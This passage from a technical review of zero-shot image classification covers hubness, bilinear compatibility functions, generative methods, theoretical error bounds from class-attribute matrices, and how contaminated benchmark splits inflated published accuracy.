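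The usual remedy, which Shigeto and colleagues recommended, is to run the regression from descriptions to image features. The photographs now stay at 1 and 4 in the example, and the descriptions shrink to 0.5 and 2. The photograph at 1 is nearest to 0.5 and the one at 4 is nearest to 2, so both answers are right. Zhang, Xiang and Gong argue more generally that shrinking the descriptions at least does not make hubness worse. The remedy is still in use ten years later, and Manigrasso, Lamberti and Morra (2026), in *Boosting zero-shot learning through neuro-symbolic integration*, map attributes into the space of image features for this reason.

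It does not work in every case. The 2019 work on 3D objects found that hubness was more severe in scans stored as clouds of points than in photographs, because the classes form less distinct clusters. It added a term to the training objective that penalises hubs, using only seen classes. Another option is to correct the search itself, for example by subtracting from each class's score its average score over many inputs, so that a class close to everything loses its advantage. If those inputs are the test photographs, however, the classifier has adapted to the unseen classes. Dinu and colleagues addressed hubness in *Improving zero-shot learning by mitigating the hubness problem* (2014), but Fu and colleagues wrote in 2017 that its causes were still under investigation.

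### Learning the match directly

A compatibility function replaces the two stages with one score. The most common form is bilinear:

F(x, y) = θ(x)ᵀ W φ(y)

θ(x) is the list of image features, φ(y) is the description of class y, and W is a table of weights. With 2,048 features and 85 attributes, W has 174,080 entries. Multiplying θ(x)ᵀ by W gives 85 numbers, one per attribute, and multiplying these by the class's row and adding up gives the score. If the 85 numbers are 2 for stripes, 1.5 for hooves, −1 for aquatic and 0 for the rest, a zebra scores 3.5, a tiger 2 and a dolphin −1.

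The calculation resembles attribute prediction followed by matching, but the training differs. DeViSE, a method from 2013, adjusts W so that the correct seen class outscores every other seen class by at least 1. For each training photograph xₙ with class yₙ, it adds up a penalty over the wrong classes y:

max(0, 1 + F(xₙ, y) − F(xₙ, yₙ))

With a margin of 1, if the correct class scores 5, a wrong class scoring 4.5 adds a penalty of 0.5 and one scoring 3 adds none. ALE (attribute label embedding) uses the same penalty, with weights that emphasise ranking the correct class first. SJE counts only the wrong class with the largest penalty. ESZSL uses squared error, which gives a solution in one formula, without repeated adjustment.

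Marcos and colleagues noted that models trained this way tend to predict attributes poorly. But because training fits all the weights together, two attributes that always occur together can share their influence instead of counting twice, as they do in a product of probabilities.

One can even fit such a function without any photographs. *CAST* (Heyden, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) starts from a trained classifier, whose last layer holds one list of weights for each seen class. It uses ridge regression to predict these lists from text descriptions, then applies the result to the description of an unseen class to get that class's weights. The score for a photograph is again bilinear. CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web, encodes the text descriptions, so the method relies on what CLIP learned about the unseen classes, if its training data included them.

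Heyden and colleagues tried 11 image classifiers with four versions of CLIP's text encoder. Accuracy on unseen classes was between 60% and 80% on AwA2 for most pairings, but only between 22% and 36% on the bird species of CUB. They also note that if a description contains something that no seen class's description expresses, the regression maps that part to zero. Any linear method fitted on the seen classes has the same limit.

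### Synthesising examples of the unseen classes

Generative methods produce the missing training examples, which turns the problem into ordinary classification. The simplest version describes each class by a normal distribution over image features. Zhao and colleagues estimated the mean and spread of each seen class from its photographs. They expressed each unseen class's description as a weighted mixture of seen descriptions, and mixed the seen classes' means and spreads using the same weights. The method assigns a photograph to the class whose distribution gives it the highest probability.

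Over 300 random choices of unseen classes, predicting each class's distribution from its description gave 72.1% accuracy on the original Animals with Attributes and 59.9% on CUB. Fitting the distributions to labelled photographs of the unseen classes instead gave 92.1% and 85.0%. These upper limits are somewhat too high, because the same photographs were used for fitting and testing. Still, the gap suggests that most of the errors came from predicting the distributions from descriptions, and fewer from assuming that the classes are normally distributed.

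Newer methods replace the normal distribution with the kind of generator described in the previous section. The generator takes a class description and random numbers that differ each time, so it can produce many different examples of each unseen class. An ordinary classifier then trains on these examples. *Incentivizing Generative Zero-Shot Learning via Outcome-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Visual Cues* (Hou, Sun and Fan, 2026) generates 4,000 examples per class for AwA2 and 400 per class for CUB and SUN.

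The descriptions limit how good the generator can be. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Adaptive and Visually Aligned Conditions for Generative Zero-Shot Learning* that the artificial examples of a class come out too much alike because all its images share one row of the attribute table. Classes with similar rows also get similar features, even if they look different. On CUB, the similarities between generated classes followed those in the table closely, with a rank correlation of 0.73, but those in the table had a correlation of only 0.45 with those in real photographs.

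Pu and colleagues address the first problem by varying the row slightly for each artificial example, with smaller variations in the attributes that best separate the classes. To address the second, they learn an additional description of each class from photographs of seen classes, so that classes that look alike get similar descriptions. With both changes, accuracy on AwA2 rose from 64.1% to 85.4%. Accuracy was 78.8% with the variation alone and 71.2% with the additional description alone.

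### What a method must know, and when

The families also differ in what they require before they can recognise a new class.

| Method | Uses photographs of seen classes | When it needs the new class's description | To add another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute prediction, nearest neighbour | Yes | At test time | Add a row to the matrix |
| Compatibility function | Yes | At test time | Add a row to the matrix |
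| CAST | No, only a trained classifier | When extending the classifier | Compute one list of weights |
| Generator plus classifier | Yes | Before the last classifier trains | Synthesise examples and retrain that classifier |
| Adapting to unlabelled test photographs | Yes | Before adaptation, with the photographs | Collect photographs and adapt again |

Lampert and colleagues described their approach as working "without the need for a new training phase", which is true of the first two rows. It is only partly true of methods that use a generator, because the generator stays the same but the final classifier changes. Manigrasso and colleagues criticise generative methods for needing to know the unseen classes in advance, although their own method needs the full class hierarchy during training.

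Whether a model has the descriptions of unseen classes during training affects what a test measures. Xian and colleagues describe the inductive setting as one where the model has access to neither images nor side information of the unseen classes during training. Read strictly, this excludes a classifier trained on examples synthesised from those classes' descriptions. The exclusion matters if the tester wants to know how a system would cope with a class that nobody anticipated, because a generative method is trained in advance for a particular list of classes. If the list is known and only the photographs are missing, training for it is legitimate.

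### How the families compare

Xian and colleagues ran the older methods on the same ResNet-101 features. The table gives percentage accuracy in the classic test on the clean split, whose unseen classes do not occur in the feature extractor's training data. GFZSL is a generative method that predicts a normal distribution for each class from its description.

| Method | Family | AwA2 | CUB | SUN | aPY |
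|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attribute prediction | Attribute predictors | 46.1 | 40.0 | 39.9 | 33.8 |
| Indirect attribute prediction | Mixture of seen classes | 35.9 | 24.0 | 19.4 | 36.6 |
| ConSE | Mixture of seen classes | 44.5 | 34.3 | 38.8 | 26.9 |
| DeViSE | Compatibility function | 59.7 | 52.0 | 56.5 | 39.8 |
| ALE | Compatibility function | 62.5 | 54.9 | 58.1 | 39.7 |
| GFZSL | Generative | 63.8 | 49.3 | 60.6 | 38.4 |

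ALE beats direct prediction by 15 to 18 points on three datasets and by 6 on aPY, so learning the match directly clearly helps. Smaller gaps are much weaker evidence. SJE scored 65.6% on AwA1 and 61.9% on AwA2, though both have the same animals and attributes, and Xian and colleagues traced the difference to the settings the method selected on each. The gap between GFZSL and ALE on AwA2 is only 1.3 points, well below that 3.7-point difference.

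The ranking also depends on the side information. On ImageNet, which has about 21,000 classes and no attribute table, the methods trained on 1,000 classes and used word vectors as descriptions. On the 1,509 classes closest to the training classes in ImageNet's hierarchy, SYNC did best with 9.3%, followed by ConSE with 7.6%, ALE with 5.4% and GFZSL with 1.5%. SYNC, which builds classifiers for new classes by combining simpler ones, had scored only 46.6% on AwA2. Mixing seen classes may work better when there are 1,000 of them. Xian and colleagues suspect that generative models need strong descriptions such as attributes. They also warn that SYNC's developers supplied the word vectors, which may have favoured SYNC.

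Recent methods score much higher, but many have also replaced the ResNet-101 feature extractor with a vision transformer (ViT), a network that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. *SAGE* (Zhang, Sun and Lyu, 2026) uses a ViT to match groups of attributes with image features at different scales, so that "big" depends on the whole picture and "paws" on small parts of it. Manigrasso and colleagues developed FLPN, and Pu and colleagues developed AAVS. All figures are for the classic test.

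| Method | Feature extractor | AwA2 | CUB | SUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLPN (2026) | ResNet-101 | 71.4 | 72.7 | 66.7 |
| FLPN (2026) | ViT | 81.0 | 76.4 | 74.8 |
| PSVMA+ (2025) | ViT | 79.2 | 78.8 | 74.5 |
| SAGE (2026) | ViT | 83.7 | 82.1 | 77.2 |
| AAVS (2026), generative | ViT pretrained with DINOv2 | 85.4 | 79.2 | 75.8 |

The two rows for FLPN show how much the extractor contributes. FLPN scores 71.4% on AwA2, about 9 points above ALE's 62.5% with the same type of network, although FLPN also retrains the network on the seen classes. Switching FLPN to the ViT adds almost 10 more points. The FLPN figures are averages of three runs, and the best ResNet-101 run on AwA2 reached 74.9%, so a lead of two or three points between papers may be due to chance.

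Better features don't help every method. AAVS builds on the generator f-VAEGAN. Without their improvements, Pu and colleagues measured 64.1% for f-VAEGAN with plain attributes on DINOv2 features, while Ye and colleagues got 75.8% from f-VAEGAN with ResNet-101. Ye and colleagues' own ZeroDiff++ reached 86.4% on AwA2 before it adapted to test photographs, slightly more than AAVS. It used two versions of ResNet-101, one trained in the usual way and one trained to place images of the same class close together. Both were trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, which the clean split excludes from its unseen classes. A ViT pretrained on other images may have been trained on pictures of the ten unseen animals.

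## Why an unseen class may be misclassified

An unseen class may be misclassified because the attribute predictors are wrong about a photograph, or because the class descriptions do not separate the right class from another even when every predicted attribute is correct. A zero-shot score combines both kinds of error.

In *Tight Lower Bounds on Worst-Case Guarantees for Zero-Shot Learning with Attributes*, Mazzetto, Menghini and colleagues (2022) treat transfer error and description error separately. Transfer error, which they call domain shift, occurs when predictors trained on the seen classes make mistakes on the unseen ones. Description error would remain even if the predictors were perfect. The 26% error that Farhadi and colleagues found with true attribute labels approximates description error.

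Better features or more varied seen classes can reduce transfer error, but only more informative descriptions can reduce description error, because no algorithm can recover information that the class-attribute matrix lacks. A tester can calculate a bound on description error from that matrix alone. Bounding transfer error in advance requires either labelled photographs of the unseen classes or strong assumptions.

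### A guarantee for both stages

Palatucci and colleagues derived the first formal guarantee for a zero-shot classifier. It covers both stages, assuming that the first uses a linear predictor for each of p yes-or-no attributes and the second picks the class whose row differs from the prediction in the fewest attributes.

They begin with the number of attribute mistakes that the second stage can tolerate. For a prediction q, let R(z) be the share of classes whose rows differ from q in at most z attributes. If there are n candidate classes, the probability that at least one of them lies that close by chance is:

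G(z) = 1 − (1 − R(z))ⁿ

The tolerated number of mistakes, τ, is the largest z for which G(z) stays below a chosen risk γ. With ten candidates and γ = 0.05, at most about 0.5% of classes may lie within τ of the prediction. With 50 candidates, the limit drops to 0.1%. More candidates therefore lower τ, as do classes with similar rows.

The next step is the number of training examples. For the predictors to make τ mistakes on average, each must have an error rate of τ/p. A standard result from learning theory gives the number of examples, M, that a linear predictor with d features needs to reach that rate:

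M ≥ (p/τ) · [4 log(2/δ) + 8(d + 1) log(13p/τ)]

Here δ is the risk that a predictor misses its target even with this many examples. For the 85 attributes of AwA2, 2,048 image features, τ = 8 and δ = 0.001, the formula gives about 1.24 million training photographs, using base-2 logarithms. AwA2 has 37,322 in total. Because the formula covers every possible distribution of the data, real predictors usually need far fewer examples.

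The last step multiplies three probabilities:

(1 − δ)ᵖ · B(τ; p, τ/p) · (1 − γ)

The first factor is the probability that all p predictors reach their target error rate. The second, B, is the binomial probability of at most τ mistakes among p attributes when each is wrong with probability τ/p. The last is the probability that no other class lies as close as the right one. In the example, the factors are 0.92, 0.59 and 0.95, and their product gives the classifier at least a 52% chance of naming a new class correctly.

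The middle factor is low because the average number of mistakes equals the maximum the classifier can tolerate. Halving the predictors' error rate raises this factor to 0.98 and the guarantee to 86%, but the formula then requires 2.8 million photographs.

The team's brain-scan experiment did not test this guarantee, since it used graded answers and a different distance.

### Where the assumptions fail

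Mazzetto and colleagues object to three assumptions behind the guarantee. The first is that the predictors learn independently, which the binomial formula requires. Predictors for attributes that occur together in the seen classes tend to make mistakes together. Suppose the 85 predictors, each with an error rate of 4/85, form 17 groups of five, and all the predictors in a group are right or wrong together. The classifier still tolerates eight mistakes, so one group can be wrong but not two. The probability of staying within the limit falls from 0.98 to 0.81, even though each predictor's error rate is unchanged.

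Another assumption is that each class has one fixed row of yes-or-no values, but this is false for the foxes in AwA2, some of which are white. If a class has 20 attributes that each appear in only 80% of its photographs, a photograph differs from the row in four places on average, even when the predictors are perfect. That uses up half of the eight mistakes in the example.

The guarantee also depends on the classes being random draws from one distribution, so that the predictors' error rates apply to classes absent from training. This was roughly true of the brain-scan experiment, where the training set always included at least three words from the same category as each held-out word. But researchers usually choose the seen and unseen classes beforehand, and the two groups may differ systematically.

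*Class Distribution Shifts in Zero-Shot Learning* (Slavutsky and Benjamini, 2023) shows how a difference between the training and test classes causes errors. Its classifiers decide whether two images show the same class without using attributes, but the same mechanism could affect attribute predictors too. For example, butterfly species in one family might differ mainly in colour, and those in another mainly in wing shape. If most training species come from the first family, the classifier learns to rely mostly on colour. It then separates species poorly when most test species come from the second family, even though the appearance of each species hasn't changed.

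One study tested the effect of changing the mix of classes between training and test, using photographs of butterflies. One family made up 10% of the training species and 90% of the test species. In a similar experiment with faces, 5% of the people in training and 95% of those in the test had blond hair. The researchers trained on many small random groups of classes, some of which the rarer type dominated by chance, and penalised differences in performance between groups. This beat ordinary training by a statistically significant margin on both datasets. The method needs some examples of the rarer type in training, so it can't help with a type of class that is missing altogether.

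### How much the descriptions must share

Romera-Paredes and Torr (2015), in *An embarrassingly simple approach to zero-shot learning*, which introduced the method ESZSL, asked how the error on unseen classes depends on the difference between the two sets of descriptions. They treat each combination of a photograph and a class row as one input, made by multiplying every image feature by every attribute value. Even if the photographs came from the same distribution, the inputs would differ between training and test because the rows differ. This turns zero-shot learning into domain adaptation, the problem of applying a classifier to inputs from a different source, for which a bound already existed:

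error on unseen classes ≤ error on seen classes + ½D + λ + a term for limited data

D measures how easily a classifier could tell seen inputs from unseen ones, from 0 (not at all) to 2 (perfectly). λ is the lowest combined error that a single classifier of the chosen type could reach on both groups.

In one of two extreme cases that Romera-Paredes and Torr work out, the seen and unseen classes have the same descriptions, so D is 0. If λ is also 0, the bound is the ordinary one for new examples of known classes. Learning is then trivial in the sense that only the class names are new.

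In the opposite case, every seen row is orthogonal to every unseen row, meaning that multiplying the two rows value by value and adding the products gives zero. Since attribute values lie between 0 and 1, this happens only if seen and unseen classes have no attribute in common. The right-hand side then exceeds 1, and since no error rate can be higher than 1, the bound rules nothing out. Mazzetto and colleagues describe the result more strongly, saying that the error can be arbitrarily large in the worst case. A bound above 1 does not prove that a method will fail, but ESZSL can only guess in this case, because its weights combine only the rows of seen classes and so give every unseen class a score of zero for every photograph.

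The aPY dataset describes each class with 64 attributes but has only 20 seen classes, which can determine the weights in at most 20 independent directions. ESZSL, like CAST, therefore ignores any part of an unseen class's attribute row outside those directions. On aPY, ESZSL did not beat the 18.1% accuracy of direct attribute prediction. Romera-Paredes and Torr suspected that there were too few classes for so many attributes. When they treated each training photograph's attribute labels as a separate class, ESZSL's accuracy rose to 27.3%.

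The bound has limited practical use. Estimating λ requires labelled photographs of the unseen classes, as Mazzetto and colleagues point out. Romera-Paredes and Torr also assumed that photographs of seen and unseen classes come from the same distribution, which excludes cases such as a pig's tail looking different from a zebra's. They left open how to calculate D from the two sets of descriptions.

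### The error that perfect predictors would leave

Mazzetto and colleagues ignore transfer error and ask how well anyone could classify using only perfect attribute predictors and the matrix. An entry of 0.9 in their matrix means that 90% of the photographs of that class show the attribute. They assume that all classes are equally common in the test, though the method works with other proportions.

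The matrix gives the frequency of each attribute but not how often attributes occur together, so many different distributions of photographs fit the same matrix. For any one of them, call it p, the best classifier looks at each combination of attributes, v, and picks the class j that is most likely to have produced it. Its error is:

Q(p) = 1 − Σᵥ maxⱼ p(v, j)

where p(v, j) is the probability that a photograph belongs to class j and shows the combination v. The bound, Q, is the largest value of Q(p) among all the distributions that fit the matrix. Nobody can guarantee a lower error from the matrix alone, because the real photographs might follow the worst distribution. Mazzetto and colleagues also prove that a classifier exists, with some random choices built in, whose expected error never exceeds Q for any fitting distribution. So Q is exactly the best possible guarantee. An actual classifier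 can still do better than Q if the attributes occur together in a helpful way.

For two classes, the bound has a short formula:

Q = (1 − largest gap) / 2

The largest gap is the biggest difference between the two classes in how often any single attribute appears. Suppose 90% of the photographs of class A show stripes and 60% show hooves, while for class B the figures are 20% and 50%. The gaps are 0.7 for stripes and 0.1 for hooves, so Q = (1 − 0.7)/2 = 0.15. A rule that answers "A" when there are stripes and "B" otherwise has this error rate, because it is wrong for the 10% of A without stripes and the 20% of B with them, which averages 15%.

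Here, hooves can't improve on that rule, however the two attributes are related, because a second attribute helps only if it sometimes changes the decision. With or without hooves, class A is more common than class B among striped photographs and less common among unstriped ones.

In another example by Mazzetto and colleagues, whether two classes can be told apart depends on how their two attributes occur together. Every entry in the matrix is 1/2, so each attribute appears in half the photographs of each class. If photographs of the first class always show both attributes or neither, and photographs of the second always show exactly one, counting attributes identifies the class of every photograph. But the same matrix also fits the case where photographs of both classes always show both attributes or neither, and then any classifier is wrong half the time. The formula gives Q = 1/2. This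 error could be removed with information about which attributes occur together, but not with a better algorithm that uses the same matrix.

With more than two classes, calculating Q means solving an optimisation problem with a variable for every class and every combination of attributes. Ten classes and 15 attributes require about 330,000 variables. With all 85 attributes of AwA2, ten classes would require about 4 × 10²⁶. A faster method divides the classes into pairs, calculates the two-class bound for each pair, adds up the results and multiplies by 2/k, where k is the number of classes. The result is never greater than Q, but it may be well below Q because the method ignores confusion between classes in different pairs.

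### Comparing the bound with real errors

Mazzetto and colleagues then compared Q with the errors of actual methods on AwA2, aPY, CUB and SUN. The methods included direct attribute prediction, ESZSL, ALE and SAE, which learns to reconstruct image features from attributes. They also included DAZLE, a later network that matches attributes with parts of an image. To keep the calculation feasible, the researchers used only a sample of the classes in CUB and SUN and up to 15 attributes per dataset, adding at each step the attribute that reduced Q the most.

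On the real photographs, the methods' errors could be far above Q. The researchers think most of the gap arises because the attribute predictors don't carry over perfectly to the unseen classes. On CUB and SUN, the errors still fell roughly in line with Q as the researchers added attributes. On aPY, the methods did about as well with 15 attributes as with all 64, which suggests that better predictors would have helped more there than longer descriptions.

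To remove transfer error, the researchers generated artificial data from the worst distribution that fits each matrix. They used the attribute values as the input and kept the distribution and matrix the same for training and testing. The methods' errors were now close to Q, and none fell below it. Because these data were built to be as hard as the matrix allows, the result confirms the theory but doesn't show that real photographs are equally hard.

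Real photographs are probably easier than the worst case, so description error is probably lower than Q. The error from other causes would then be larger than the gap between observed error and Q. Poor transfer to the unseen classes is only one of those possible causes. The predictors may also be poor on new photographs of the seen classes, and the rule for combining attributes may be a bad one, such as a product that assumes independence.

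### Predicting which classes will be confused

The two-class formula takes seconds to apply to every pair of unseen classes, and a tester can do this before training anything. Suppose the unseen classes are zebras, okapis and dolphins, with these invented frequencies:

| Class | Stripes | Hooves visible | In water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Okapi | 0.70 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Dolphin | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |

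The bound is 0.375 for zebra and okapi, 0.025 for zebra and dolphin, and 0.05 for okapi and dolphin. The zebra and okapi pair gives Q ≥ (2/3) × 0.375 = 0.25, so nobody could guarantee an accuracy above 75% from this matrix. Adding the attribute "striped torso" would help, because okapis have stripes only on their legs and hindquarters. If the attribute's frequency is 0.95 for zebras and 0.02 for okapis, the bound for that pair drops to 0.035.

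Mazzetto and colleagues checked whether such bounds predict real mistakes. For each method, they averaged the bounds for the pairs of classes it confused and divided the result by the average over all pairs. A ratio of 1 means mistakes are no more frequent among pairs that the matrix barely separates than among other pairs.

| Method | aPY | AwA2 | CUB | SUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attribute prediction | 3.65 | 3.44 | 2.96 | 3.09 |
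| ESZSL | 3.94 | 3.11 | 3.38 | 3.45 |
| SAE | 1.20 | 3.33 | 3.65 | 3.55 |
| SJE | 5.09 | 3.37 | 3.32 | 3.44 |
| ALE | 4.89 | 3.56 | 3.68 | 3.59 |
| DAZLE | 3.93 | 3.07 | 3.87 | 3.51 |

All the ratios are above 1, and most lie between 3 and 4. The exception is SAE on aPY, where accuracy was only 16.5% and mistakes were spread almost at random. So the matrix predicts the pattern of mistakes well, but not how many there will be.

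The calculation works only if the matrix contains frequencies. If all its entries are 0 or 1, the formula gives 1/2 for classes with identical rows and 0 for all other pairs. For aPY, CUB and SUN, Mazzetto and colleagues calculated the frequencies by averaging attribute labels over the photographs of each class, including the unseen ones. A tester who withholds those photographs from training can do the same, but someone with no photographs of a new class has to estimate its frequencies.

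Other methods make the same kind of mistake. *Image-free Classifier Injection for Zero-Shot Classification* (2023) examined the worst case of a method that adds unseen classes to a trained classifier. The classifier labelled only 5% of tree sparrow photographs correctly when it could choose from both seen and unseen birds, and it seemed to rely on properties close to those of tree sparrows. *DOFA-CLIP* (2025) reports that a model for satellite images often confused "sparse residential" with "medium residential" and "annual crop" with "permanent crop". These names give little indication of the boundary between the classes.

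In text classification, the missing information may be a labelling convention. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) examines 34 test sets where a zero-shot model did not match the method in the original paper. The causes it lists include rules that annotators followed but the label names don't express, and codes whose names carry no meaning. A person given only the label names would face the same problem.

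### Newer theory

Recent theorems often show that a classifier is right if its error is small compared with the distance between classes. Nearest-neighbour matching, for example, is right if the predicted attributes are closer to the correct class's row than half the distance from that row to its nearest neighbour. *Distributed Zero-Shot Learning for Visual Recognition* (2025) bounds the attribute error by the sum of two quantities, divided by a constant. The first is the error in converting image features to attributes and back. The second is the distance between the photograph's features and those computed from its class's row. This distance is large when a class looks different from what its description suggests, and measuring it requires photographs of that class, so the theorem can't replace a test.

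*Beyond Heuristic Prompting* (2026) describes each class by a set of concepts and estimates a score from them. The resulting classifier's error rate exceeds the lowest possible error rate by at most the probability that the margin between classes is no more than twice the largest score error. Adding concepts reduces only part of the score error.

Models such as CLIP have no class-attribute matrix, and the information passes through captions instead. Mehta and Harchaoui (2025), in *A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction*, compare such a model with an ideal classifier that predicts labels directly from images. They split the difference into three parts:

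- Residual dependence is the information about the label that an image contains and its caption does not. If a caption contains everything in the image that matters for the label, this part is zero.
- Prompt bias is the mismatch between the descriptions that the user writes for a class and the captions that images of the class would really have.
- Estimation error comes from having a limited number of training pairs and descriptions.

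Like description error, residual dependence and prompt bias would remain even with unlimited training data. The user can fix prompt bias by writing better descriptions, but no caption can fix residual dependence.

To measure prompt bias, Mehta and Harchaoui used ImageNet photographs with their original Flickr captions. They described each class with either 18 standard phrases or real captions from other photographs of that class. The real captions did better with about ten or more per class, and the gains levelled off at about 100. For one model, accuracy rose by almost 15 percentage points without any change to the network. These captions came from examples of the classes, so they give more information than a zero-shot test would normally allow.

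Descriptions from a language model had mixed results. For textures, they raised top-five accuracy by nearly 20 percentage points on two models. For flowers, a single phrase that added "a type of flower" to the class name often did better than the descriptions.

*Statistical Consistency and Generalization of Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, the zero-shot error is limited by how far training falls short of the optimum. The paper follows a framework by Oko and colleagues that, as Mehta and Harchaoui note, assumes prompt bias and residual dependence are both zero.

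Mehta and Harchaoui's theorem also assumes that a given image has the same distribution of possible captions in the test as in the training data, though the mix of images may differ. If photographers in the training data mostly call okapis "zebras", for example, the theorem does not cover a test that uses the correct names.

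## Choosing which classes to hold out

Transfer error and description error both depend on which classes the tester holds out. On the original Animals with Attributes, ESZSL scored 79.5% on the ten animals that most papers held out, but Zhao and colleagues found that it averaged 67.8% over 300 random choices of ten. A zero-shot score therefore depends on both the classifier and the split, which is the division of a dataset into seen and unseen classes.

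### What a sound split keeps apart

A split is sound if the unseen classes had no influence on the classifier before the test. In *A New Split for Evaluating True Zero-Shot Action Recognition*, Gowda, Sevilla-Lara and colleagues (2021) express this as a requirement that the unseen classes overlap with neither the seen classes nor the classes used to train the feature extractor.

Tuning can also let unseen classes influence the result. Most methods have settings that training does not fix, such as λ in ridge regression. The value that works best on new photographs of seen classes may work badly on new classes, so testers set aside some of the seen classes as validation classes and compare settings on those. In Animals with Attributes, the 40 seen classes are split into 27 for training and 13 for validation. The split is 100 and 50 in CUB, 580 and 65 in SUN, and 15 and 5 in aPY.

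Xian and colleagues measured the effect of skipping this precaution when they tried to reproduce a published result for SSE, a method that describes images and classes as mixtures of seen classes. On AwA1, they got 64.9% when they chose the settings on validation classes and 73.8% when they chose them on the test classes. The published result was 76.3%.

Validation classes are themselves a small sample. Xian and colleagues repeated their comparison with three different validation sets and the same test classes. Accuracy hardly changed on CUB and SUN but varied on aPY and, for some methods, on Animals with Attributes. The classes in aPY and Animals with Attributes differ more from one another, so each validation set favours different settings.

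### Classes that the feature extractor already knew

Until 2017, most papers used what Xian and colleagues call the standard splits. These kept the unseen classes out of the training set, but the feature extractor had usually been trained on ImageNet, with about 1,000 labelled photographs for each of 1,000 classes. The audit compared the unseen classes with the ImageNet classes.

| Dataset | Unseen classes | Of these, in the ImageNet training classes |
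|---|---|---|
| Animals with Attributes | 10 | 6: chimpanzee, giant panda, leopard, Persian cat, pig, hippopotamus |
| aPY | 12 | 7: monkey, wolf, zebra, mug, building, bag, carriage |
| SUN | 72 | 6: restaurant, supermarket, planetarium, tent, market, bridge |
| CUB | 50 | 1: indigo bunting |

A network that has learned to separate giant pandas from 999 other classes produces features in which pandas already form a tight group, so the zero-shot method only has to attach the right name to that group. All the methods did better on test classes that were also in the network's training set than on the rest.

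Xian and colleagues drew up clean splits to replace the standard ones, with the same numbers of classes. They also held out some photographs of the seen classes for the generalised test. The table gives accuracy on the standard split, then on the clean one.

| Method | AwA1 | CUB | aPY |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 80.6 → 53.0 | 33.4 → 33.3 | 8.3 → 8.3 |
| SYNC | 72.2 → 54.0 | 54.1 → 55.6 | 39.7 → 23.9 |
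| ALE | 78.6 → 59.9 | 53.2 → 54.9 | 30.9 → 39.7 |
| GFZSL | 80.5 → 68.3 | 53.0 → 49.3 | 51.3 → 38.4 |
| Indirect attribute prediction | 48.1 → 35.9 | 27.1 → 24.0 | 22.4 → 36.6 |

All 13 methods lost between 9 and 28 points of accuracy on AwA1 when tested on the clean split instead of the standard one. SAE, the best on the standard split, lost the most. In the ranking across datasets and validation sets, SYNC fell from second to seventh, while GFZSL stayed first. In the earlier conference version of the audit, which covered ten methods, SYNC led on the standard splits and ALE on the clean ones, so anyone who picked a method from the published scores would probably have picked the wrong one.

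The drop does not measure contamination alone, because the clean split also replaced the test classes, and the new ones may be harder or easier. On aPY, nine of the 13 methods scored higher on the clean split, although more than half of the old test classes had leaked. The clean test set has 7,924 photographs and the 12 Yahoo classes have only 2,644, so the clean split must hold out some of the PASCAL classes instead. The case for contamination is stronger on AwA1, because every method scored lower there on the clean split, while accuracy changed little on CUB, where only one class had leaked. A tester could isolate the effect by keeping the unseen classes fixed and comparing two extractors, one trained with those classes and one without.

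Xian and colleagues found other irregularities when they reran published code:

- SYNC's result on SUN, 62.8%, came from a feature extractor trained on MIT Places, a collection of scene photographs that shares classes with SUN. With an ImageNet extractor, SYNC got 59.1%.
- SSE and ESZSL reported SUN results on ten test classes instead of 72, which makes the test easier. ESZSL scored 64.3% on the short list and 57.3% on the full one, though the image features also differed.
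- SAE's published 84.7% on AwA1 was the share of all photographs that it labelled correctly, which gives more weight to animals with many photographs. Averaging over classes reduced it to 82.0%. SAE had also used better image features than its competitors.

*A Generative Model For Zero Shot Learning Using Conditional Variational Autoencoders* (2017) reports 85.8% accuracy on the standard split of Animals with Attributes, but describes such results as inconclusive under a strict definition of zero-shot learning.

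### The same problem in video

Researchers studying actions in video kept using contaminated splits for several more years. They usually trained their feature extractors on Kinetics-400, a collection of clips of 400 actions. Gowda and colleagues found that Kinetics-400 covers 70 of the 101 classes in the test collection UCF101, 29 of 51 in HMDB51, and 13 of 16 in Olympics.

Comparing names alone would have missed many of these overlaps. For example, most clips in the UCF101 class "typing" show people at computers, so it overlaps with the Kinetics class "using computer". The team ran a network trained on Kinetics over every test clip, recorded the labels it predicted, and then compared the class names with a language model. They removed a class from the unseen set if it matched a Kinetics class exactly, if one class contained the other ("cricket shot" and "playing cricket"), or if the network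 and the language model both matched it to the same Kinetics class ("apply eye makeup" and "filling eyebrows"). They kept "pizza tossing" because the Kinetics clips of "making pizza" don't show anyone tossing a pizza.

All six methods in the classic test did worse on the clean split than on ten random splits of the same size. The largest drop, on HMDB51, was from 30.6% to 21.7%. Gowda and colleagues attribute the drops to contamination. Consistent with this, a method that had removed the overlapping classes from Kinetics before pretraining lost less than two points. But three older methods that used hand-designed motion features, with no pretraining that could leak a class, still lost 5.6 to 8.4 points. Part of the drop must therefore have another cause, probably that the actions without a counterpart in Kinetics are harder.

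Another remedy is to skip pretraining. In *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019), Sylvain, Petrini and Hjelm trained their networks without any other dataset, and *Zero-Shot Learning from scratch (ZFS)* (2020) proposes this as a separate benchmark. Training from scratch makes the test much harder, because the network must learn even basic visual features from the seen classes.

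### Distance between seen and unseen classes

Even with clean splits, the tester can make the test easier or harder by choosing unseen classes closer to or further from the seen ones. In ImageNet, this distance can be measured in hops, because the class hierarchy comes from WordNet, a database of English concepts. A hop is one step up or down the hierarchy, for example from "raptor" to "vulture". The usual test takes its unseen classes from within two hops of the 1,000 seen ones, from within three hops, or from all the remaining classes. Xian and colleagues found that SYNC did best on all three sets.

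| Unseen classes | Number | Guessing | SYNC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within two hops | 1,509 | 0.07% | 9.26% |
| Within three hops | 7,678 | 0.013% | 2.29% |
| All remaining | 20,345 | 0.005% | 0.96% |

The last column doesn't show the effect of distance alone, because the list of candidates also grows from row to row. SYNC scores about 195 times the guessing rate on the full list, compared with about 140 times on the shortest one. Studying distance alone requires keeping the number of unseen classes the same.

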